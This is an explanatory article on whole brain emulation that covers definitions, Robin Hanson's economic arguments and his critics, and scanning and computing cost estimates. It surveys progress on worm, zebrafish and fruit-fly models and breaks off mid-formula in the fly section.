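# Whole brain emulation and uploading: feasibility, Robin Hanson's economics, and practical consequences

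## What is an upload, and how would one be made?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to reach human-level machine intelligence by copying a brain instead of designing a mind. Engineers would scan a human brain in very fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would respond to the world in essentially the way the original brain would have. An upload is a running emulation of a particular person, with that person's skills and memories. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the Oxford report whose definitions the field still uses, called brain emulation "only a theoretical technology". This is still true for humans, as nobody has made an upload.

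Supporters of whole brain emulation think they could copy a brain without first understanding how thought works, which sets the idea apart from other routes to machine intelligence.

### What a brain is made of

A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down an outgoing fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the next cell. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and, by Sandberg and Bostrom's count, at least a hundred trillion synapses.

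A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. It shows which cells can influence which others, but it does not by itself show how strong each influence is or how a given cell reacts to its inputs. Neuromodulators (substances that change how neurons signal) and glia (non-neuronal cells that feed and support neurons) also matter.

Brains also change as they learn. These changes in synapses and wiring are called plasticity; for example, a synapse may respond more strongly after repeated stimulation. Uploading depends on learning leaving physical traces, because a sufficiently good scan of a dead brain might then recover what its owner knew. Ralph Merkle's Xerox technical report *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) cites early evidence from sea snails. The same identified synapse looked different under the microscope in trained and untrained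 animals, and the difference correlated with the synapse's strength. This is encouraging, but a change in a snail's synapse is much simpler than a person's memories of childhood.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level functions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between emulation and simulation. Both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so by running the system's internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation need not reproduce them.

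Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that even a recording of everything a person saw and did would be enough, since it would contain far too few bits to fix the strength and position of every synapse.

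They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next under a rule *f* that takes the current state and the inputs *I*, and let a second rule *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state and its own rules, *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if its outputs stay close to the brain's for the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, pairing each model state with a brain state makes *F* the same as the brain's rule *f*. The diary model can get many outputs right with an *F* that is nothing like *f*.

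Taken strictly, this definition would rule out emulating any brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Under this standard, an upload would have to say something its original might have said, but not exactly what the original would have said.

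A model can count as an emulation and still be a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against recordings of the real brain.

### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers start by recording neurons in living brains, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules that glow when a cell is active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch how the others respond. They need these recordings to set the model's parameters and later to check its predictions.

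These methods are difficult to use for a human upload because they are invasive, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future. They propose studying worms, flies and small fish to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then applying the results to brains for which they have mainly a structural map. An upload of a particular person would then be based largely on a scan of that person's brain, combined with rules for cell behaviour learned from other animals.

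The scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom looked for non-destructive methods and found little. Magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain cannot resolve anything much smaller than eight micrometres, because water molecules drift in the tissue, and the thinnest nerve fibres are more than a hundred times finer than that. They also considered replacing a living brain bit by bit with artificial parts, but judged this harder than sectioning a dead one. The first person uploaded would therefore be either already dead or prepared to die in the process.

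Next, software reconstructs the connectome by lining up the images and following each neuron from one section to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The modellers must then assign a strength to every synapse and electrical properties to every cell, but electron microscopy shows very little of the molecules that determine those properties. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can make out the synapses, and it retains chemical labels that help identify what each part does.

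Finally, the modellers run the emulation. For this they need a neuron model, which is a set of equations for how a simulated neuron responds to its inputs. The model may treat the cell as a single point or divide it into many electrical compartments. They also need rules for plasticity, without which the emulation could react but not learn.

The model also needs a body, real or virtual, to supply sights and sounds and carry out its movements. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad, but that crude eyes and fingers would be enough for some jobs, such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

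### Porting a program nobody understands

In his article, the economist Robin Hanson explains the appeal of uploading by comparing it to porting software, which means moving a program to a kind of machine it was not written for. Suppose a firm depends on an old payroll system and nobody knows why it works. Programmers who know the language it was written in can still translate it instruction by instruction, and the new version will calculate the same wages. They don't need to understand payroll, as they would to write a new system from scratch.

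In 1994, Robin Hanson compared artificial intelligence to trying to write a program from scratch, and uploading to porting an existing program to a new computer. In this comparison, the brain's "language" is the behaviour of its small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes in response to the signals it receives. They would then identify every unit in a real brain, measure its state, trace its connections and combine the results into a model of the whole brain.

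Sandberg and Bostrom similarly say that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change. If some brain-wide rhythm turns out to be essential to thought, it should appear in a correct model without anyone programming it in. But they add that researchers need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect and to tell whether the emulation works.

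Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that some level of detail between single atoms and the whole brain is enough for an emulation, and that everything below it can be summarised. Computers and lasers both have this property. An emulator of a computer, for example, can track ones and zeros and ignore the currents in each transistor. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom state plainly that whole brain emulation will fail if brains are like turbulence in this respect.

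The writer Timothy Lee disputes the comparison with porting software. He argues that computers are easy to emulate because people designed them to a specification that shows which details matter. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and small errors could grow as they do in a weather forecast.

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, that evolution has done some of what a designer would do. Brains, unlike weather, process signals, and anything that processes signals reliably has to shield them from the countless other physical events in the same material. He noted that 200,000 people then had artificial ears, which work without modelling a natural ear in detail, and that people on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters can still do most of what their jobs require.

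Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* seems right about the ears. Engineers built the artificial ear using a century of knowledge about turning sound into electrical signals, not by scanning an ear and porting it. Lee also accused Hanson of changing his position, from needing no understanding of the brain to needing models of its parts. That charge is weaker, because Hanson's 1994 article already said that porting requires knowledge of the language. The drugs are better evidence than the ears, but they show only that a living brain tolerates disturbance when all its self-correcting machinery is in place. A model might lack some of that machinery.

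The physicist Richard Jones raised a related objection in his review of Hanson's later book on the subject. A computer chip's physical structure is separate from the information it handles. Jones says a brain has no such clean separation, because processing information continually alters the synapses through molecular changes. He concludes that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule. Hanson replied, in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, that engineers already make chips with reconfigurable circuits, and that by the same reasoning no model of a lung or a muscle could be useful unless it tracked every molecule. He also expects scans to need a good deal of chemical detail.

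This shows that rewiring is no barrier in principle. It doesn't show how much chemistry must be modelled to capture the rules of learning, which may be the harder part of the problem. A simplified model of a synapse could be accurate for a second of signalling and still be wrong about a year of learning. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle how much detail is necessary.

### Any brain, or one person's

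A generic emulation is a model of a human brain that pools data from many brains and represents no particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom would call a model built only from data about the species a simulation, but it would meet the 2025 definition of emulation if it reproduced the right causal processes. At best, a generic emulation would have the full human range of behaviour and capacity to learn, but it would lack anything that a particular person had learned. Two lawyers may both know contract law, but there is no reason to think they store it in matching synapses, so averaging their brains would not preserve that knowledge.

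Hanson's economic argument depends on uploads. His central claim is that a copy of a skilled worker can start work at once, with no childhood to pay for and no training. A generic emulation, which isn't a copy of any particular person, would have to go to school first. Someone might educate one and then copy the graduate, which would lead to much the same economics, but only after years of schooling.

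The standard for a useful worker is also lower than the one some people would want for themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success above a recognisable copy of one brain, including an emulation that can fill a human social role, such as a job, one that is conscious, and one that is a continuation of the original person. Hanson needs only emulations that can do a job, and has written that the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be "plenty sufficient" for his purposes. People who hope to be revived this way want more. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), which concerns the preservation of people for possible revival, describes many disagreements about how much detail a scan must capture to preserve personal identity. Most people in that debate therefore favour keeping as much of the brain's molecular structure as possible.

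### How the idea developed

In a 1989 report, Merkle predicted that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away", and suggested that studying natural brains might be quicker than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch. Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* brought the idea to a wider public at about the same time. Hanson published his article in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a two-day workshop for specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing, which Merkle and Hanson attended. Sandberg and Bostrom turned its results into their roadmap the next year. In 2016 Hanson expanded his economics into a book, *The Age of Em*, named after his word for an upload. The *State of Brain Emulation Report* of September 2025 reviews the seventeen years of technical progress since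 the roadmap.

The engineers and Hanson have mostly worked on separate parts of the subject. The 2007 workshop and the 2025 report both set aside social and philosophical questions. Hanson assumes that the engineering succeeds, and in 1994 he also assumed that it would succeed before anyone built human-level artificial intelligence by other means. A reader who thinks both assumptions unlikely may still want to know what would follow if uploading worked.

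## What would have to be measured and computed?

The answer depends on how much detail an emulation needs, and nobody knows that yet. Sandberg and Bostrom dealt with the uncertainty in 2008 by costing every option. Their roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at the Oxford workshop. The first three are too coarse to represent single neurons, and the last tracks quantum interactions between molecules. These are their estimates for running a human brain in real time at six of the levels between:

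| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | which neurons connect, and when each one fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | concentrations of neurotransmitters and small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | amounts of each protein, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
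| 8. Protein complexes | the states of proteins that join together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 10. Single molecules | the position and velocity of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected a level between 4 and 6 to be enough. Two thought parts of the model might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. The participants also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. That target has changed little since. Researchers now usually talk about cubes 10 to 20 nanometres across, and a 10-nanometre cube has nearly the same volume as the 5 × 5 × 50 block from 2008.

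### Scanning

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes resolve far finer detail and have produced nearly all existing connectomes. Some pass electrons through tissue that has already been cut into thin sections. Others photograph the surface of a block of tissue, remove a very thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photograph the fresh surface.

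Scanning speed is the problem. The fastest machines split the electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They collect 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million a second, after allowing for downtime and sample changes.

If each voxel is 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre holds 10¹⁵ of them, and a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres holds 5 × 10¹⁷. At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would need about 80 years to image a mouse brain, and twenty would need four. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres is 2,400 times as large, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. To finish in a decade, 19,000 machines would have to run day and night. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000, a difference within the factor-of-two uncertainty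 in the sustained rate. Each machine costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way. The figure of 80 microscope-years is a projection, although people sometimes repeat it as if the scan had taken place.

The images would also take up about 2.4 zettabytes, since a scan of a human brain would contain about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at two bytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the size of the brain, and cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. However, existing software can compress such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold. Compression would also cut the data flow from the microscopes during a one-year scan from about 600 terabits a second to about 5, which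 looks manageable. But engineers would have to decide what to discard before anyone knows which details matter.

*Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* argued in 2010 that scanning was close to impossible because cutting the brain finely enough to expose every synapse would destroy at least half of the material to be examined. Researchers have since weakened this objection by tracing neurons from section to section through entire fly brains and through parts of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Damage is still a problem, though. Missing sections cause many of the tracing errors, and clean cuts get harder as brains get bigger.

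### Making the tissue larger

Expansion microscopy dates from 2015. Technicians soak a thin slice of brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue. They then loosen the connections between proteins and add water, which makes the gel swell and the tissue expand with it. A 24-fold expansion makes a 15-nanometre detail 360 nanometres wide.

The chemical labels are fluorescent antibodies, which mark chosen proteins in colour in the same image that shows the cells' shapes. With the right labels, researchers can tell a synapse that excites the next cell from one that inhibits it. They can also find gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), which electron microscopy often misses.

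LICONN, demonstrated in 2025, traced neurons in mouse brain tissue about as accurately as electron microscopy does, using a standard and fairly cheap microscope. But it took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace, a human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years, several times as long as with electron microscopes. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already collect voxels about fifty times as fast, but at a coarser resolution. If engineers could reach that speed at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall below 20,000 microscope-years.

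Nobody has tried to expand anything close to the size of a human brain. A 1.2-litre brain expanded twenty-fold in every direction would become almost ten cubic metres of gel. Technicians would have to process it in pieces and keep distortions small enough to match the pieces up again.

### Turning pictures into wiring

An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if the sections are 20 nanometres thick. The tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two separate neurons. For a large neuron in mouse cortex, a proofreader needs about 40 hours to correct only the nearby branches of its axon, which costs $400 at $10 an hour.

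Proofreading used to be the largest cost by far. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 report on mapping a mouse brain from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. The report estimated the cost of imaging at $200 million to $300 million and the cost of proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion.

PATHFINDER, a Google system from 2025, automates much of the checking. It first proposes many ways of joining the fragments into neurons. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, then uses a wider area of the image to score how closely each proposal resembles a real cell. In a preprint, the developers reported an 84-fold increase in how much tissue a proofreader could check. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this result came from high-quality images from one type of microscope, and that other researchers have yet to confirm it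 on different data.

Even if the 84-fold gain holds everywhere, it would bring a mouse wiring diagram much closer to feasible than a human one. Proofreading would fall from forty hours per neuron to about half an hour. For a mouse's 70 million neurons, that would cost a few hundred million dollars at the same wage. For a human's 86 billion, it would take some 20 million people working full-time for a year. Schons calculates that a human wiring diagram would cost a billion dollars only if the whole process came down to one cent per neuron. He estimates about $100 billion for the first human diagram and tens of billions for each later one, assuming that software will by then do practically all the proofreading.

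Protein barcodes might avoid the problem. Viruses carry genes into the brain that make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if a section between them is missing. Twenty-five proteins, each present or absent, give about 34 million combinations. That is far too few to give every neuron in a human brain a unique barcode, but neurons with the same barcode will mostly be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about ten million neurons in a human brain would have the same barcode as a cell they synapse with.

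E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is developing the method for whole mouse brains. Getting the genes into every cell is the hard part, because one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of cells when injected into the blood. Only living cells can make the barcode proteins, so a person who wanted to be uploaded would need the treatment before death, and it couldn't help with an already preserved brain.

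### What the wiring leaves out

A person's wiring is nearly the same asleep as awake, yet the brain behaves very differently, so even a perfect connectome is not enough.

A scan might supply some of the missing numbers. In slices of mouse cortex, researchers compared electron microscope images with electrical recordings and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. If this holds across the brain, modellers could estimate a synapse's strength from its size. Receptor types are harder to infer because they look alike in an electron microscope, and the same neurotransmitter can have different effects on different receptors. Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, determine how easily the cell fires and in what pattern. They too are mostly invisible without chemical labels.

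Neuromodulators also carry signals that don't follow the wiring. Hundreds of neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, spread between cells and can act for much longer than an ordinary synaptic signal. Researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides. Glia also affect how neurons signal, and nobody yet knows how much of their activity a model must include.

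Measuring how each neuron in a human brain behaves, instead of inferring it, is far beyond current methods. The best optical methods can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse, but they measure each one only about once a second. Schons estimates that a full recording of a human brain would need 17 trillion measurements a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to cover little of a large brain, partly because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they enter.

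Recordings can mislead. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, a researcher has to stimulate one neuron and watch the other. Many different model settings can also reproduce the same recorded activity, and some will go wrong in new situations. The plan for human brains therefore relies heavily on rules that researchers would first work out in small animals, where they can stimulate cells freely. Schons calls this approach speculative, though he thinks too few people are working on it.

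### Why learning is harder than signalling

Neuroscientists have studied electrical signalling for more than a century, and they can test a model of it within seconds by stimulating a cell and comparing its recorded response with the model's prediction. Models of learning are much harder to test because learning goes on for hours, days or years.

Many models use a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the synapse from neuron A to neuron B becomes stronger if A fires a few tens of milliseconds before B and weaker if B fires first. The simple version doesn't match what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts, so researchers have added rules for groups of spikes and for the calcium that flows into the cell. Brains also grow new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks.

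To check such rules properly, researchers would need to watch the same synapses change during ordinary life. But electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both require dead tissue, so researchers can image each synapse in full detail only once. They can record from cells in a dish for longer, but a dish poorly reproduces the conditions of ordinary life.

Learning may also be more sensitive to chemistry than moment-to-moment signalling is. Benzodiazepine sedatives, for example, can leave a patient able to talk but poor at forming new memories. Hanson's point about workers on mild drugs is therefore better evidence about signalling than about learning, where a small chemical change can do a good deal of harm that isn't immediately obvious.

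Many current models leave out lasting changes in synapses (plasticity). An emulation built this way could not learn a new colleague's name or improve at its job.

### A neuron as an equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest models of a neuron that fires. It treats the whole cell as a single point with a voltage *V*:

τ · d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *R* · *I*

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons and *R* is the resistance of the cell's membrane. Without input, *V* leaks back towards its resting value *V*₀ at a speed set by τ. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

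Suppose the cell rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and has a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds. An input that would raise the voltage by 15 millivolts doesn't make it fire, however long it lasts. An input that would raise it by 25 millivolts makes the cell fire after 32 milliseconds, and then about 31 times a second if the voltage resets to rest each time. The calculation takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond.

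In a real neuron, the effect of an input depends partly on where it arrives. Two signals that reach the same branch of a dendrite at nearly the same time can set off a local electrical surge, whereas the same two signals on separate branches might do very little. The simple model misses this because it treats the neuron as a point with no branches.

A five-compartment model divides the cell into five connected parts, such as the cell body and several stretches of dendrite, each with its own voltage. The current between neighbouring compartments is proportional to the difference in their voltages, *g*(*V*₁ − *V*₂), where *g* is how easily current flows between them. Each compartment can also have its own ion channels. Modellers usually describe these with the 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track how sodium and potassium channels open and close. Solving the equations for a single compartment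 can take over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond.

### How many chips?

Simulating a human brain with 86 billion five-compartment neurons and 170 trillion synapses, all updated 10,000 times a second, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Synapses account for 98% of that. A synapse with simple short-term changes needs only eight operations per update, or 80,000 a second, but there are about two thousand synapses for every neuron. Each neuron needs about 3.45 million operations a second, near the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for mouse neurons, and all the neurons together need about 3 × 10¹⁷.

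An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 67 trillion operations a second on its general-purpose circuits. Its circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers are much faster, but they help little with a brain's sparse and irregular connections. Dividing the operations per second that the emulation needs by 67 trillion gives about 209,000 chips.

The total is much lower than the roadmap's 10²² for level 5, although both estimates describe the electrical behaviour of parts of cells. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for about ten thousand compartments per neuron, while this estimate uses five. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations, but other researchers have built neuron models with thousands. If five are too few, the computation needed will rise accordingly.

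A program that did the calculation in this straightforward way would be limited by memory bandwidth long before it was limited by arithmetic. Each synapse takes up about 16 bytes, so all the synapses in the brain take up 2.7 petabytes. Reading all of that 10,000 times a second would take about nine million H100s, each reading 3 terabytes a second.

Most of those updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so almost nothing happens at a given synapse in a given ten-thousandth of a second. A more efficient program would update a synapse only when a spike arrived, working out in one step how its state had changed since the last one. Each update takes about a hundred operations. At one spike a second per neuron, the total falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which about 5,000 H100s could in theory perform.

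But idle synapses take up as much memory as busy ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 2.7 petabytes would fill 34,000 chips. Lasting plasticity requires extra numbers for every synapse and might double the total. Storing some numbers less precisely would save part of that, leaving perhaps 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses could reduce the total to one petabyte, or 12,500 chips. A reasonable range is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which includes Schons's estimate of 20,000 for the simplest neurons. The lower end is less certain, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing most of its weak synapses. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed.

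The chips must also exchange messages. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips, with far fewer synapses than a real brain and with wiring guessed from a coarse MRI scan. The model ran at 1/120th of normal speed. Schons attributes the slow speed mainly to communication between chips, which spent much of their time waiting for messages.

Communication also limits how fast an upload could think. At normal speed, each chip has 100 microseconds to finish its calculations and exchange spikes before the next update. At ten times normal speed it has ten microseconds, but with 20,000 H100s, each chip would need about eleven just to update its neurons, even at reduced precision, before exchanging any spikes. Uploads on this sort of hardware might run a few times faster than people, but not hundreds of times faster, though special-purpose hardware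 could make that possible.

None of these estimates properly covers hormones, some non-neuronal cells or changes in wiring, all of which Schons says an emulation must include. They also leave out the resources needed to fit the model to data, which Zanichelli and colleagues say they cannot yet estimate reliably.

### What if the molecules matter?

Clow suspected that an emulation would need at least level 8, because proteins do much of a cell's work and what they do depends on their shape. His example was prion diseases such as mad cow disease, in which a protein changes from its normal shape to a harmful one and ruins the brain. By the roadmap's figures, level 8 needs 10²⁷ operations a second, which would take about 15 trillion H100s. If Clow were right and there were no shortcut, uploads could not run on anything like present computers.

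However, Clow suggested that a model might not have to calculate how each prion protein folds. It could record only whether the protein is in its normal or harmful shape, which takes one bit. A commenter on his post argued that proteins obviously matter, and that the main question is whether modellers can treat all neurons of a given class alike and still predict how one brain differs from another.

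An emulation may need to reproduce a molecule's effects without tracking its movements. Atom-by-atom simulations of ion channels cover millionths of a second at most, so researchers use them to improve simpler equations rather than to simulate whole cells. Prion disease shows that a badly abnormal protein can severely damage a brain, but it doesn't show that emulating ordinary thought requires tracking the shape of each protein.

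The small-animal experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues propose could help to settle which details an emulation needs, if the recordings and the chemically labelled scan came from the same animal. Researchers could build a model with every detail they had measured, then remove the details one at a time. If the model still predicted the animal's behaviour without a particular receptor or peptide, they could leave it out. If the predictions remained poor however much detail they added, that would be a serious warning for the whole project of brain emulation.

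Emulating small animals would leave some questions about human brains open. Experiments on a fly that remembers an unpleasant smell for a day would test a learning rule only over that day, while a surgeon depends on skills that have lasted for decades. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more elaborately branched than a fly's. But it makes sense to start with small animals, if only because they are cheaper to emulate. Schons thinks a serious attempt to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million, roughly a thousandth of what he expects the first human wiring diagram to cost.

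## How far has brain emulation come?

Nobody has built an emulation that does most of what its animal can do, even for a worm with 300 neurons. Work on the fruit fly has come closest. Researchers have mapped its whole nervous system, and a simple model based on the brain's wiring has correctly predicted how real flies respond to certain tastes and touches. In March 2026 a start-up announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but the movements in its video depended heavily on parts that engineers had added.

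### A minimum standard

The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum requirements for a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish between cell types and work on the timescale of single spikes. Each neuron must be at least as detailed as a point neuron, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The web edition defines "nearly all" as 95% of neurons, while the full report uses 90%. The best fly model falls between these figures, so it meets only the full report's threshold.

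This is a low standard because it doesn't require plasticity or neuromodulators. Even an emulation whose synapses never change could meet it. The team's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), rates twelve well-known models on ten features and finds them strong on connectivity but weak on tests of behaviour.

The table shows the largest wiring maps and single-cell recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues found for five species.

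| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in enough detail to see synapses | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | whole nervous system, in several animals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80%, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | whole brain and nerve cord | those in the upper third of the brain |
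| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | tiny samples in patients |

### The worm

In 1986, researchers published the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, after 15 years of tracing its neurons by hand on printed photographs. Critics of brain emulation often ask why there is still no convincing digital worm forty years later.

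The worm's wiring doesn't reliably predict how signals travel between its neurons. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the connectome, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and no existing model of it includes them.

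The recordings are also limited. One of the best datasets covers about 150 neurons in the worm's head, recorded in 16-minute sessions at fewer than two images a second. Schons blames the worm's wriggling. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, and no current program can track all the shapes its body makes.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl. Its programmers had to borrow many cell properties from other species, and signals in the model run from the nervous system to the body but not back. In BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, signals run both ways. Its virtual worm has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid. As it moves, its sensory neurons respond to changes in the concentration of a chemical that attracts it, and it zigzags towards the source.

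BAAIWorm's neurons are far more detailed than those in any whole-brain fly model, each with many electrical compartments and up to 14 kinds of ion channel. But the modellers checked only five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells, and estimated the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, though a good fit doesn't show that the settings are right. When they removed the synapses or the gap junctions, the simulated worm no longer moved forward properly, so the network contributes to the movement.

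The model also includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, fewer than half, so it fails the minimum standard. It has one behaviour and cannot learn, whereas a real worm can learn to seek out a smell it has come across with food.

Simeon and colleagues left out the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even if that worked, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

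Two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, even though largely the same neurons touch each other. Nobody knows how much these differences matter. An upload of one particular worm might have to reproduce them, even if a general model of the worm could ignore them.

### The zebrafish larva

A zebrafish larva is almost transparent, so researchers can record activity in most of its brain through a microscope. ZAPBench, a dataset from 2025, tracks more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours. The researchers held the fish's head still and showed it nine kinds of visual scene, including moving stripes and flashes of light. They also recorded signals from the nerves that drive its tail and used those signals to move the scene as if the fish were swimming.

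Programmers compete to predict what the fish's brain will do next. One team trained a neural network on most of the recording from eight of the nine scenes, then tested it on the rest and on the ninth scene. In the ninth, the network predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish didn't help. This is a long way from emulation, because the network doesn't include the fish's wiring and the microscope took only about one image a second, much too slow to catch single spikes.

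ZAPBench is valuable mainly because the researchers kept the fish's brain and imaged it again with an electron microscope. Once the researchers finish tracing the neurons, modellers will have both the activity and the wiring of the same brain. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome in about a year. It seems to be late, since Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, published in September 2026, lists the larval zebrafish brain among those that scientists still hope to map.

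A smaller study suggests what researchers could learn from such data. Vishwanathan and colleagues traced about 3,000 neurons in a part of one fish's brainstem that keeps the eyes steady. They built a very simple model in which a connection's strength depended on its number of synapses. From this wiring, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This is good evidence that wiring can reveal function, although keeping the eyes steady is one of the simpler things a brain does.

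A robot called simZFish can hold its position in a real stream by sight. It looks more impressive but is weaker evidence, because its designers based the controller on recordings of neural activity, with each unit representing a whole group of neurons, so the robot doesn't test what a connectome can do.

### The fruit fly's brain

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant. Proofreading the first version took 33 person-years.

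Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the map into a working model by adding remarkably little to it. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire point with the same threshold and the same timing. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = *W* · *s*ⱼ · *n*ᵢⱼ

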